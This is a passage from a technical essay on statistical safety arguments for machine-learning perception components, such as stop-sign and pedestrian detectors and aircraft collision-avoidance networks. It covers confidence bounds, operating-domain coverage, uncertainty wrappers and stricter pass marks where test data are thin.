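| Also a GPS check | 0.0025 | about 192 | 0.0015 | about 106 |

In this example, a labelling error rate of 1 in 1,000 reduces the margin in the calculation more than all the driving outside the domain does. Rechecking the labels may therefore be the easiest way to increase that margin, and it requires no change to the network.

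The last two limits with label errors are probably too generous. Subtracting 0.001 from t after giving credit for warnings assumes that the monitor also flags 30% of the misses hidden by wrong labels, although testers never measured it on those. A poster from the same group, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, in *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, gives a combined formula without that assumption:

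Pr(unflagged miss) ≤ t · (1 − s − d) + s · (1 − g) + w · (1 − s)

Here g is the share of out-of-scope use that the car detects, w is the labelling error rate, and t now refers to the misses that testers can see. With the same numbers, the limit is about 0.0007 with warnings and 0.0011 with both warnings and the GPS check. These limits allow about 41 and 70 misses respectively, instead of 76 and 106. The stricter version is easier to defend because a half-hidden sign may well be as hard for the monitor as for the network.

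Besides being correctly labelled, test data must be new to the network and representative of the operating domain. Kläs and colleagues list both as conditions but do not quantify failures to meet them, so their calculation would not account for an unrepresentative share of snowy images.

### What the 99.99% covers

When several bounds each hold with 99.99% confidence, the confidence that they all hold can be lower. The bounds on the network's miss rate and the monitor's detection rate may each be wrong with a probability of up to 0.0001, so the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 0.0002. The out-of-scope probability, the performance of the GPS check and the labelling error rate also need bounds, which makes five in total and reduces the guaranteed joint confidence to 99.95%.

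For the statistical bounds, testers can fix the problem by requiring 99.998% confidence in each. This lowers the number of misses allowed in the basic test only slightly, from 149 to about 144.

This repair does not work for the out-of-scope probability, because it rests partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues say that developers usually cannot derive it from statistics alone, and that the experts should be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. Taken literally, this means that at most one such estimate in 10,000 may be too low, and no expert has a track record long enough to show that. A modest error in the estimate matters more than the question of joint confidence. If s is really 0.001 rather than 0.0005, a component that just meets the limit of 0.0015 has an unflagged-miss probability of about 0.0025, a quarter above the target.

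Developers can estimate the labelling error rate by having several people label the same images and counting disagreements, but this method misses errors that all the labellers make, such as overlooking the same half-hidden sign.

Field data can correct some of these estimates. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, including Adler from the Fraunhofer group, 2025) proposes collecting data on the assumptions in a safety case and expanding the product's use as the argument gets stronger. A manufacturer might start with a few supervised cars and count how often they leave the operating domain. This would work well for border crossings but less well for changes nobody has thought to record.

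### As low as reasonably practicable

Kläs and colleagues do not think meeting the target is enough, so a second branch of their safety case must show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) describes this as a British regulatory principle that requires people to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be disproportionate to the benefit.

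The second branch matters most when the target is easy to meet. Kläs and colleagues imagine a new warning system for a small risk that people have always accepted. A system that often fails to warn is still better than none, so the target may be lenient, and developers could meet it with many cheap improvements still to make. Similarly, if a network trained on thin data meets its average target despite poor results in snow, the numerical branch gives developers no reason to collect more snowy images, but the second branch does, as long as the cost is reasonable. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, so the second branch doesn't set a pass mark for snow.

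Conversely, a developer may do everything practicable and still miss the target. Kläs and colleagues apply this to labels. In their experience, making label errors rare enough to ignore would usually cost far more than is reasonable, so developers have to reduce the errors as far as they can and count the remaining ones against the target.

*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the group, presents a tool for the first of these steps. The software lets data scientists produce evidence for a safety case in the programming environment they already use. In a demonstration on traffic-sign images, an algorithm picks out labels that are probably wrong, and people check and correct them.

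Researchers have not settled on this two-branch structure. Wolny and colleagues report that researchers do not agree on which structure suits which conditions, and that no detailed safety case yet exists for AI in industrial machinery.

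## Measuring coverage and drawing the operating domain from the data

The stop-sign calculation requires a clearly defined operating domain and test images that represent everything inside it. The domain "public streets in Germany" is easy to define, but it includes snow, tunnels, roadworks and low sun, and the developers cannot tell from the definition how many images of each they need.

Experts usually define the operating domain before collecting data. They list the attributes that matter, such as weather and lighting, give each a range of values, and send engineers to collect data that fill the ranges. If some conditions end up with too little data, the stated domain is larger than the data support. A 2026 proposal is to collect the data first and then draw the domain's boundary around them. Both approaches require a way to tell well-covered conditions from thinly covered ones.

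### Counting combinations of conditions

The simplest method is to divide the domain into boxes and count how many contain data. If developers describe each image by ten attributes with five possible values each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, far too many to photograph. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed checking small groups of attributes instead, an idea they adapted from hardware testing. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are only 1,125 pairs of values to cover. They call this projection coverage because looking at only two attributes amounts to projecting the data onto a plane.

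Experts can also give each value a weight, and the product of the weights is the number of images required. If snow has a weight of 20 and night a weight of 10, the dataset needs 200 images of snow at night. Coverage is then:

coverage = Σ min(images found, images required) / Σ images required

Both sums run over every pair of values. Because of the minimum, surplus sunny images cannot make up for missing snowy ones.

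Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) built the measure into an open-source toolbox, *nn-dependability-kit*. Their example has five attributes (weather, time of day, lane, bend and road surface), which give 72 combinations but only 57 pairs of values. Six photographs cover 6 of the combinations (8.3%) and 32 of the pairs (56%). The toolbox also works out which image to collect next. In the example, this is a cloudy night on a dry road, in the inner lane of a right-hand bend, which would add seven pairs. Users can exclude impossible pairs, such as sunshine at night.

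All six photographs show the same place on a motorway near Munich. Location is not one of the five attributes, so six photographs from six countries would have received the same score.

Pairwise coverage also misses failures that occur only when three conditions combine. A pedestrian dataset might contain pale coats in snow by day, dark coats in snow at night, and pale coats on dry nights. Every pairing of pale coat, snow and night appears, but no image shows all three together. In the ten-attribute example, a few dozen well-chosen images can cover all 1,125 pairs, but 40 images can contain at most 4,800 of the 15,000 triples. Developers can require every triple, or every one of the 131,250 groups of four values, but each step makes the dataset more expensive.

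The score is also an average. If each pair requires one image, a dataset that lacks only snow at night scores 99.9%, so the list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage.

### A boundary drawn around the data

Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts' descriptions of complex environments are often incomplete, which is a problem when certification rules require a complete description. Their tool, autoSAFE, derives the operating domain from records of conditions in which a system has operated. Each record is a short list of numbers, such as altitude and speed.

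The tool first sets some records aside for later and merges near-duplicates among the rest. The remaining records are the anchor points. Around each anchor it places a bell-shaped curve, whose height at a condition x is the affinity between x and that anchor:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

Here d is the distance from x to anchor i, and σᵢ is the width of the curve. (The full method allows a different width for each attribute.) The affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The tool then combines all the curves:

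α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

A condition belongs to the domain if its combined affinity reaches a chosen threshold. Several moderately close anchors can together produce a high combined affinity. A condition two widths from a single anchor has an affinity of 0.14, but this rises to 0.77 if it is two widths from each of ten anchors.

The widths control how tightly the boundary fits the data:

σᵢ² = (κ − λ) · exp(−η · dᵢ) + λ

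In this formula, dᵢ is the distance from anchor i to its nearest neighbour, κ sets the largest width, λ sets the smallest, and η sets how quickly the width shrinks as dᵢ grows. An isolated record therefore gets a narrow curve and adds little to the domain. With 1,000 anchors and the settings used in most of the experiments, an anchor whose neighbour is at the median distance keeps its affinity above 0.5 out to about 1.9 times that distance. For an anchor whose neighbour is four times as far away, affinity drops below 0.5 at 0.4 times the median distance.

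The first version of the paper, from January 2026, used fixed values for κ and η. The October revision uses an artificial domain, a square ten units wide with one corner cut off, to show why this was a mistake. With more anchors, the tails of the curves added up and the boundary spread outwards, and its greatest overshoot grew from about 1.0 to 3.4 units. The revised method ties all three parameters to the median spacing between anchors, so the curves narrow as data accumulate, and the overshoot shrank to 0.1 units.

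If developers have examples of conditions that must stay outside the domain, the tool checks each example's affinity and keeps shrinking the most influential curves until every affinity is below a limit. Christensen and colleagues suggest that this limit could depend on how severe a failure would be, as assurance levels do.

The records set aside at the start determine the threshold. Developers choose what share of legitimate conditions they will accept excluding by mistake, say 1%, and the tool sets the threshold so that no more than that share of future records should fall below it. This holds only if future records come from the same distribution as the set-aside records. A 1% limit requires at least 99 set-aside records. In tests on artificial domains with that limit, the tool wrongly excluded between 0.6% and 1.1% of legitimate conditions.

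The more dangerous mistake is to accept an unfamiliar condition as familiar, and the threshold does not guarantee against it. In the same tests, which also used limits of 5% and 10%, the tool excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of the points outside the true domain. An arbitrary threshold can do much worse. In one test with five attributes and 1,000 anchors, a threshold of 0.5 let in 86% of the outside points, because more curves overlap when there are more attributes. The researchers tested artificial domains with up to twelve attributes, but Cheng and colleagues say in their toolbox paper that a practical road project can easily have 40.

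Ordinary statistical methods for estimating density did slightly better than autoSAFE on most of the artificial domains. Christensen and colleagues built autoSAFE for certification, where it helps that the same records always produce the same boundary, regardless of their order. It also handles gaps better than the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the records. When the true domain consisted of two separate discs, the hull also included the empty space between them.

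### Two collision-avoidance systems

The aviation test used two experimental systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. VCAS advises them to climb or descend, and HCAS advises them to turn left or right. Both use neural networks because the conventional version needs more memory than current aircraft computers have. They suit the test because their operating domains are already documented. The VCAS domain covers situations where the other aircraft is within 3,000 feet above or below, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing or descending at up to 3,000 feet per minute, and the closest approach is at most 40 seconds away. Its remaining input is the system's previous advice.

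Christensen and colleagues gave the tool 622,110 recorded states for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS, then compared each derived domain with the written one at a million points.

| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the derived domain that lies inside the written domain | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Share of the written domain that the derived domain includes | 63.3% | 65.5% |

The derived domains rarely extended beyond the written ones, but they left out more than a third of each. Christensen and colleagues attribute this gap to states missing from the records rather than to an error in the reconstruction. If they are right, more than a third of each written domain was not represented in the data.

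More records of the same kind would not have helped. When the researchers gave the tool only 5,000 randomly chosen VCAS records, the derived domain still included 63% of the written one, so the other 617,000 records added almost nothing to coverage.

These figures are for the loosest threshold in the test. At a threshold of 0.9999, the share of the written domain included falls to 56% for VCAS and 41% for HCAS. The choice of threshold strongly affects where pilots may rely on the system, so it has to be justified.

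In another test, the researchers declared the part of the VCAS domain with less than 300 feet of vertical separation and eight seconds or less remaining off limits. The derived domain wrongly included 4.2% of the test points in that region, or 0.55% when the researchers also gave the tool examples of forbidden states. The convex hull included 55%.

As with the stop-sign recogniser, shrinking the domain helps only if the aircraft can detect encounters outside it and has a fallback. A runtime monitor could track the affinity and warn the crew as it falls, before the aircraft reaches the domain's boundary.

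People also have to watch for conditions that never vary in the records. The other aircraft flew level in all the VCAS data, so its vertical speed carried no information and the researchers left it out of the calculation. The affinity therefore would not change if the other aircraft started to climb, and an expert would have to add "level flight only" to the domain by hand. The HCAS calculation, meanwhile, wrongly treats bearings of 179° and −179° as far apart, although they differ by two degrees.

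The new method therefore only partly reverses the usual order. Experts still choose the attributes before anyone records them, and they decide how to measure distance between values. A record of a condition also does not show that the network handled it well. Christensen and colleagues say that affinity does not determine whether a condition is safe. They offer the method as partial support for meeting EASA's requirements on complete and representative data, not as proof of compliance.

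### Do errors follow the gaps?

Coverage matters for safety only if components do worse where data are thin. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, tested this on image classifiers. The networks they studied consist of units that are either on or off for a given image. They compared the pattern of active units for each test image with the patterns for the training images. The more training images have similar patterns, the higher the density around the test image. They then derived a limit on the error:

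error ≤ nearby training error + (1 / density) · √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Halving the density doubles the second term. The limit applies to an error rate averaged over similar patterns and is too loose to use as a predicted failure rate, so Ji and colleagues used it only to rank images.

The density-based limit was tested on two types of network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Discarding the test images with the highest limits raised accuracy on the rest by up to 20 percentage points, averaged over different cut-offs. Some of the test sets included images from other collections, so part of that gain may come from removing these. At finding errors on familiar kinds of image, a standard measure of the network's confidence did slightly better than the density-based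 limit.

The experiments also show that an image can be in a dense region by one measure of density and in an empty one by another. Ji and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen, and checked how often a ranking rated a house number less reliable than a CIFAR-10 image. Guessing would give 50%. Their own ranking achieved 89% for one network and 92% for the other. A separate statistical model of image density achieved 8%, which means it nearly always rated the house numbers as more typical than the CIFAR-10 images.

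A more recent experiment varied the amount of data directly. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to plug a USB connector into a slot without pressing too hard or touching protected areas of the circuit board. Before each movement, a second network estimates the risk of a violation and its own epistemic uncertainty about that risk. If either is too high, a recovery program takes over. They trained this safety network on 20, 100 and 200 recorded movements from one region where failures occur, and tested all three versions on the same 50 new ones. The estimated uncertainty fell steadily as the data increased.

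This is evidence that the uncertainty estimate varies with the amount of data. The experiment doesn't show whether the failure rate does too, because the reported results don't include how often each version misjudged a movement. The estimate also comes from a trained network, so it could be wrong in a situation unlike any in the data.

In the same work, the robot had an average of 32 unsafe events in three hours of training when the recovery program responded only to predicted risk. When the program also responded to uncertainty, the average was 15, and the trained robot succeeded in 83% of attempts instead of 66%. Some of the improvement may come from having a second reason to intervene, but the result suggests that movements with little data behind them were more often dangerous.

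Neither study varied how well the training data covered a named condition and then counted failures in that condition. For the pedestrian detector, this would mean training separate versions on 200, 2,000 and 20,000 images of snow at night and comparing their miss rates on one large test set from other snowy nights. Developers could then estimate how much filling a gap in the data would improve safety.

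### Full quotas and biased images

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* raises a more basic objection, that filling every box does not make a dataset representative. Most image datasets are quota samples, in which the collectors decide how many images they want of each kind and then take whichever are convenient. Pollsters have used quotas for decades and know their weakness. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that a sample of Italian towns, selected to match the country on certain variables, gave poor results for other variables.

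Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians on ploughed streets and 20% on unploughed ones, and that snowy encounters are split equally between the two. The true miss rate in snow is then 11%. If the recording cars keep to ploughed streets, the test will show 2%, and a million more images from those streets will only make the developers more confident in the wrong figure. The paper cites a real survey of 250,000 people that was about as accurate as a random sample of ten.

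The paper's own calculation overstates the problem, however. It assumes a correlation of 0.1 between whether an image is in the dataset and whether the network gets it right, and finds that a dataset containing half of all possible images would then be no better than a random sample of 100. But the same paper gives a limit that allows a correlation of 0.1 only if the dataset contains at least about 1% of all possible images. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.000003. Small correlations can still cause large errors when the dataset is such a small share of all possible images, as the snow example shows. The size of the error depends on how differently the network performs on the images that people tend to collect and on the rest, so developers can reduce it by changing how they collect images, without having to collect a large share of all possible ones.

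The objection is strongest against a failure rate measured on such a dataset. It is weaker against using coverage to find gaps, since a missing combination is missing however people collected the other images. But covering every combination proves little, because the attributes people can name may not be the ones that affect the network's errors. An engineer may think of snow and darkness while the errors depend on road texture or how the camera compresses images.

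Measuring density inside the network, as Ji and colleagues did, avoids the need to name attributes, but it can miss gaps in coverage. If a network has learned to treat a pale coat and a snowbank alike, an image of the coat will seem well covered by the training images of snow. Other tests count how many of a network's units the test images activate. Similarly, a high count may only mean that the test set has the same gaps as the training set, according to the paper on dataset construction.

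The one remedy the paper accepts is random sampling, where it is possible. A hospital can test a network on every X-ray it took in a year, and the result will hold for that hospital as long as its X-rays don't change much. A carmaker could similarly save images at random moments from its whole fleet. Such a sample would include unploughed streets in the right proportion, whether or not anyone had thought of them, but it would contain few images of any rare condition. The developers would still have to collect extra images of snow at night, preferably from randomly chosen streets, and decide how strict a pass mark to set while those images remain scarce.

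## Stricter pass marks where data are thin: grading by region and situation

Developers who have divided the operating domain into regions, such as snow at night or rain by day, can set a pass mark for each. One way to make the mark stricter where data are thin is to hold every region to the same claim and let the number of tests in a region determine how many failures it may have. The table illustrates this for the claim that a component fails at most 1% of the time, with 95% confidence. Its numbers are calculated from the binomial formula, not taken from any standard.

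| Independent tests in the region | Failures allowed | Highest measured failure rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% |
| 473 | 1 | 0.21% |
| 299 | 0 | 0% |
| Fewer than 299 | Cannot pass | – |

A measured failure rate of 0.8% passes with 10,000 tests but not with 1,000, because chance affects small samples more. A component that really fails 1% of the time would have eight failures or fewer in about a third of samples of 1,000 tests.

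Stricter pass marks also reject more good components. A component with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would almost certainly pass with 10,000 tests, but its chance of passing is 44% with 1,000 tests and 22% with 299. To have a 90% chance of passing with 299 tests, a component would need a true failure rate of about one in 2,800.

If a region fails, the developers can collect more test data, improve the model, exclude the region, or add a fallback there. Collecting more data is the obvious choice when there were too few tests to pass, but developers have to decide the number of tests in advance. If they run 299 tests and, after a single failure, continue to 473, a component with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing at either point, rather than 5%.

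If the model failed too often in a region, developers have to improve it, perhaps by training it on more images from that region. They then have to test the retrained model in every region, including those where the old one passed. Excluding a region helps only if the car can tell when it has entered it, as the stop-sign calculation showed. A fallback, such as driving slowly enough to rely on radar, lets developers accept more failures from the component, but they also have to test the fallback in the region where data are scarce.

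### CUBICS: an estimate for each situation

The CUBICS framework, which Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, calculates performance region by region. Engineers choose conditions such as weather and time of day, and each combination of their values is a "situation". The calculation requires an estimate of how often each situation occurs and a count of successes and failures in each. The counts can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a vehicle without controlling it.

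The calculation uses subjective logic, a method of reasoning with probabilities that keeps track of how much evidence supports them. For r successes and s failures:

expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

This amounts to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A situation with no tests has an expected success rate of 50% and an uncertainty of 1.

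*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) applies the same formulas to learned components. Suppose one component succeeds in 49 of 50 tests and another in 4,900 of 5,000. Both have a measured success rate of 98%, but the uncertainty is 0.038 for the first and 0.0004 for the second. Their expected success rates are 96.2% and 98.0%. An ordinary binomial bound shows the difference more clearly. With 95% confidence, the first component succeeds at least 90.9% of the time and the second at least 97.6%.

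The uncertainty depends only on the number of tests, so no single value is low enough for every requirement. By the 3/n rule, a run with no failures supports a failure-rate limit of p only if the uncertainty is below about two-thirds of p. That means below 0.0067 for a limit of 1% and below 0.000067 for a limit of one in 10,000.

CUBICS combines its estimates for each situation into an overall estimate, weighting each by how often the situation occurs. It can also handle uncertainty about which situation a result came from. If there is an 80% chance that it was raining when the component failed, CUBICS counts 0.8 of a failure under rain and 0.2 under dry conditions. It splits successes in the same proportions, although a failure is more likely than a success to have come from the harder situation.

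Herd and colleagues first simulated eight situations with known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates, with wider margins for rarer situations. This confirms that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold, as they did in the simulation.

They then trained YOLOv12-Large, an object detector, on the BDD100K driving images and counted how many people it found in the 10,000 validation images. Recall is the share of people it found. The last column of the table is a binomial lower bound calculated from their counts.

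| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty | Recall supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 | 64.8% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 | 63.8% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 | about 54% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 | about 9% |

A detector that misses a third of people is too unreliable for a carmaker to use, but its counts illustrate how a graded requirement would work. Suppose the detector has to find at least 55% of people in every situation. It passes in clear daylight but fails on rainy nights, even though its measured recall there is above 55%, because a sample of 375 people is too small to rule out luck. It would pass with the same recall on roughly 700 people, so the developers might reasonably start by collecting more test images.

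More test images would not help in fog at dawn or dusk, because even the upper bound on recall there is about 42%. The developers need a better detector, an exclusion or a fallback. Herd and colleagues give this situation as an example of recall that appears adequate but uncertain, which doesn't fit a figure of 25%. All these bounds are calculated as if each person were an independent test, but the 22 people in fog may come from only a few images. If so, the true margins are wider.

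The weighted average of all situations was 65.3%, necessarily the same as for the pooled images because the weights came from those images. CUBICS would give a different average if a manufacturer used the operational profile of a foggy coastal city, for example. The weighted average was 21 times as uncertain as the pooled figure because it includes the uncertainty about thinly tested situations and about how often each situation occurs.

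### What the estimate does when evidence runs out

When there is little evidence, the two imaginary tests strongly affect the result. For example, the validation images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an expected recall of 33% and an uncertainty of 0.67. Herd and colleagues prefer this to 0%, which would be far too precise after one test. But the 33% comes entirely from the imaginary success, so an engineer who looked only at the expected value would overrate the detector.

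Engineers can also start from a different assumed success rate. In fog at dawn or dusk, assuming 10% gives an expected recall of 21.7%, and assuming 90% gives 28.3%. In clear daylight, the same change in assumption changes expected recall by 0.04 percentage points. Herd and colleagues consider this sensitivity desirable because engineers must then state their assumptions where they lack data.

A pass mark should refer to a bound taken from the framework's probability distribution, not to the expected value. The expected value reaches 99% after only 98 tests without a failure, when the distribution still gives a 37% chance that the true failure rate exceeds 1%. Using a bound brings the minimum back to about 298 tests without a failure.

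Wrong weather labels are a bigger danger for rare situations than for common ones. Herd and colleagues' formulas suggest that such errors can create false precision for fog at dawn or dusk. If a classifier wrongly assigned just 1% of the clear daytime results to that situation, the 42 extra results would outnumber the 22 real ones. Expected recall would double to about 51%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03. Herd and colleagues imitated a faulty weather classifier by moving up to half of the clear daytime results into other situations, but they conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false precision.

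The framework also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation. Herd and colleagues point out that failures may cluster in conditions that nobody has defined as separate situations, such as dark clothing at night, and that missing a nearby pedestrian matters more than missing a distant one behind a car. CUBICS never discounts old results, so its estimates can become outdated as performance drifts. The overall estimate leaves out any situation nobody has thought to define.

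### Uncertainty wrappers: finding the groups from errors

With CUBICS, engineers choose the situations in advance. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) instead describes an uncertainty wrapper, a separate program around the component that estimates the probability that the current output is wrong. The wrapper identifies the situations based on where the component makes mistakes.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how to build such a wrapper. Developers first list quality factors, conditions that might make an input harder to interpret, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian. A decision tree then splits a set of examples by these factors, one at a time, into groups with similar error rates. One group could contain pedestrians more than 15 metres away in heavy rain.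 The developers count the errors in each group on a second, representative dataset and calculate an upper confidence bound on the group's error rate. In use, the wrapper identifies the input's group and reports that group's bound.

Thin test data therefore make the system more cautious while it is running. At 99.99% confidence, a group with 100 cases and no errors gets a bound of 8.8%, and one with 10,000 cases and no errors gets 0.09%. If the car switches to a fallback whenever the bound exceeds 1%, it will use the fallback for every input in the first group until the developers have at least 917 cases with no errors. They don't have to withdraw the component from the region, since the car relies on it less there.

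Gerber and colleagues tested this on pedestrians in a driving simulator. They used 1.2 million cases with evenly varied weather to find the groups, and 402,040 cases with weather drawn from ten years of German records to set the bounds. On another 400,884 cases, the bounds almost never understated the error rate.

However, a tree's bounds can change abruptly from one group to the next, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may get a much lower bound than one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways of smoothing these transitions, such as averaging many trees, and found that all of them made the estimates overconfident. Their comparison may exaggerate the problem, because the usual way to measure overconfidence gathers cases with identical predictions and checks how many were errors. Smoothed predictions are rarely identical, so many of these sets may have held a single case, with an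 error rate of either 0% or 100%. Even so, a bound based on the errors counted in one group is easier to defend than a blend of several groups' bounds.

The choice of factors depends on the component. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) compared five sets of factors for analysing blood samples, because different factors influenced the errors of different models.

The bounds also depend on counting independent cases correctly. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) extended the wrapper to series of images of the same traffic sign. To set the bounds, they took 392 recorded series and applied 28 combinations of artificial rain, darkness, dirt and other defects to each, producing 10,976 series. These cover many conditions but only 392 recordings of real signs. If half of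 a group's cases are copies of the same few signs, a bound calculated as if they were all independent will be too low.

### Smaller cells, and who marks the answers

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the input space much more finely, into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. The overall failure probability is then:

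λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability under the operational profile that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of failure within that cell. This is Pai's sum over all inputs, with the inputs grouped into cells.

The method has four steps. Developers first choose the cell size from the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. They then estimate the operational profile by spreading each data point into a smooth bump and adding up the bumps. Next, they feed the model random inputs from each cell and count its wrong answers. Finally, they combine the results from all the cells and calculate an upper confidence bound. The main example, which classifies points on a square, has 62,500 cells.

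Counting wrong answers requires knowing the right ones. If a cell contains a labelled data point, Dong and colleagues apply its label to the whole cell. If it contains points with conflicting labels, they assume that the model always fails there. But most cells are empty, and for these they treat the model's most common answer within the cell as correct.

A model that confidently gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell therefore gets a perfect score there. The results on three artificial datasets are consistent with this concern.

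| Dataset | Error on the test set | Failure probability from the cell method |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The measured error is about one and a half times the cell estimate when data are dense, and nearly ten times the estimate when they are sparse. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the models' robustness to small changes in the input, which may be part of the reason. But thin data also leave more cells in which the model's own answers are the standard for correctness, so the assessment can become more lenient where it should be stricter.

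The published upper bounds don't correct for this. The bound for the sparse dataset is also 0.83%, to two decimal places. Dong and colleagues' formula would give about 1.6% with the variance they report, but that is still only a fifth of the measured error.

Dong and colleagues call the voting rule a strong assumption and suggest that people could label cells where the model may be doing badly. A more cautious rule would count every empty cell as a failure, as Dong and colleagues already do for cells with conflicting labels. This would be less harsh than it sounds, because the operational profile determines each cell's weight and most empty cells represent inputs that will never occur. Photographs have far too many cells to examine, so they assess only a sample of cells around existing images, and regions without images are left out of the calculation.

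### Discounting a test result for poor coverage

None of these methods measures how well the data cover the operating domain. Herd and Burton come closest, by reducing confidence in a test result when the dataset has gaps. Their example is a network that recognises German traffic signs. It found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. The small sample alone gives a range of 95.6% to 99.1%. (Herd and Burton call this a 95% interval, but the numbers match a 99% interval. At 95% the range would be 96.2% to 98.9%.)

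They then discount the result twice. First they account for errors in the network's confidence scores, which lowers the bottom of the range to 94%. Then they multiply the belief in the result by the dataset's coverage of the required combinations of conditions, and add the remainder to the uncertainty. Herd and Burton try a range of values for coverage rather than measuring it. With 99% coverage, the bottom of the range falls to 91%, and with 90% coverage it falls to 70%.

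This is a kind of graded requirement, and a very strict one. If coverage is c, the uncertainty is at least 1 − c, however many tests the network passes. By the uncertainty formula, 90% coverage limits the evidence to the equivalent of 18 tests, and 99% coverage to 198. Neither is enough to support a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence, which would take about 99.3% coverage even with a million images and no failures.

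These limits follow from the rule for combining beliefs, and nobody has derived them from how networks behave. Herd and Burton say empirical work still has to show how well their results match the real statistical uncertainty. A single coverage score also treats all regions alike, so if a dataset had plenty of sunny images but no snowy ones, the score would lower confidence in the results for sunshine as much as in those for snow.

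### Grading by training data

Except for this discount, everything above depends on the amount of test data, not training data. A region with 10,000 test images gets the lenient mark of 83 failures whether it has 200 training images or a million. This is statistically correct, because if the tests are independent and represent the region, the bound holds no matter how the developers trained the network.

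The case for also considering the training data is that an unrepresentative test is more dangerous when those data are thin. Tests may not represent the region, for example if the recording cars kept to ploughed streets. A network trained on plenty of images from many kinds of snowy street has some basis for handling a street that the testers missed, while one trained on 200 images from a few nights has much less.

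To turn this into a requirement, developers would need to measure training coverage in each region, perhaps with the metrics for pairs of conditions or for density. They would also need to know how the failure rate changes with coverage, which researchers have yet to test experimentally for a named condition. Finally, they would need a rule that sets a stricter mark where coverage is poor. The rule might require 99% confidence instead of 95% in any region with fewer than 1,000 training images. With 1,000 tests, such a region could then have at most two failures, instead of four, and still pass.

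Another way to make the pass mark stricter is to raise the prior weight in subjective logic, which is the 2 in its formulas. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explains that higher values require more evidence before uncertainty falls. With a weight of 10 in thinly trained regions, a component would need five times as many tests to reach the same uncertainty. But both the weight of 10 and the threshold of 1,000 images are arbitrary, and a regulator could reasonably ask why they weren't 5 and 10,000.

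An uncertainty wrapper might avoid the need for an arbitrary rule if developers included the density of training data around an input as one of its quality factors. If the network makes more errors where density is low, the tree will split on density, and the bound for each group will come from counted errors. Groß and colleagues already mention that a wrapper could use similarity to the development data to check whether an input is in scope. Low-density groups would often have few test cases too, so their bounds would be high until someone collected more. The method would still fail for poorly covered inputs that score high on the chosen measure of density, like the house numbers that one statistical model rated as typical.

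### How finely to divide

Smaller regions are more uniform but have fewer tests each. Suppose developers have 30,000 independent tests and a component that fails once in 1,000 times in all conditions, a tenth of the 1% limit. If all the tests count as one region, the component passes easily. If the tests are divided equally among 100 regions, each region has 300 tests and passes only if none of them fail. The component would then miss the pass mark in about 26 of the 100 regions by chance. With 200 regions of 150 tests each, no region could pass, even with no failures.

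Herd and colleagues suggest arranging situations in a hierarchy, so that evidence from related situations can be used to assess rare combinations. Results from rain at night and fog by day might then support an estimate for fog at night. This requires fewer tests but assumes that the related situations are similar. If fog and darkness together cause an error that neither causes alone, the estimate will miss it.

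More regions also mean more chances to pass by luck. At 95% confidence, a region with a failure rate just above 1% has up to a 5% chance of passing. If 100 such regions each had the full 5% chance, about five would pass wrongly, and the chance of at least one false pass would be 99%. To be 95% confident in all 100 passes together, developers would need 99.95% confidence in each, which raises the minimum per region from 299 tests without a failure to 757. Adding regions therefore makes the pass mark stricter for all of them, including those with plenty of data.

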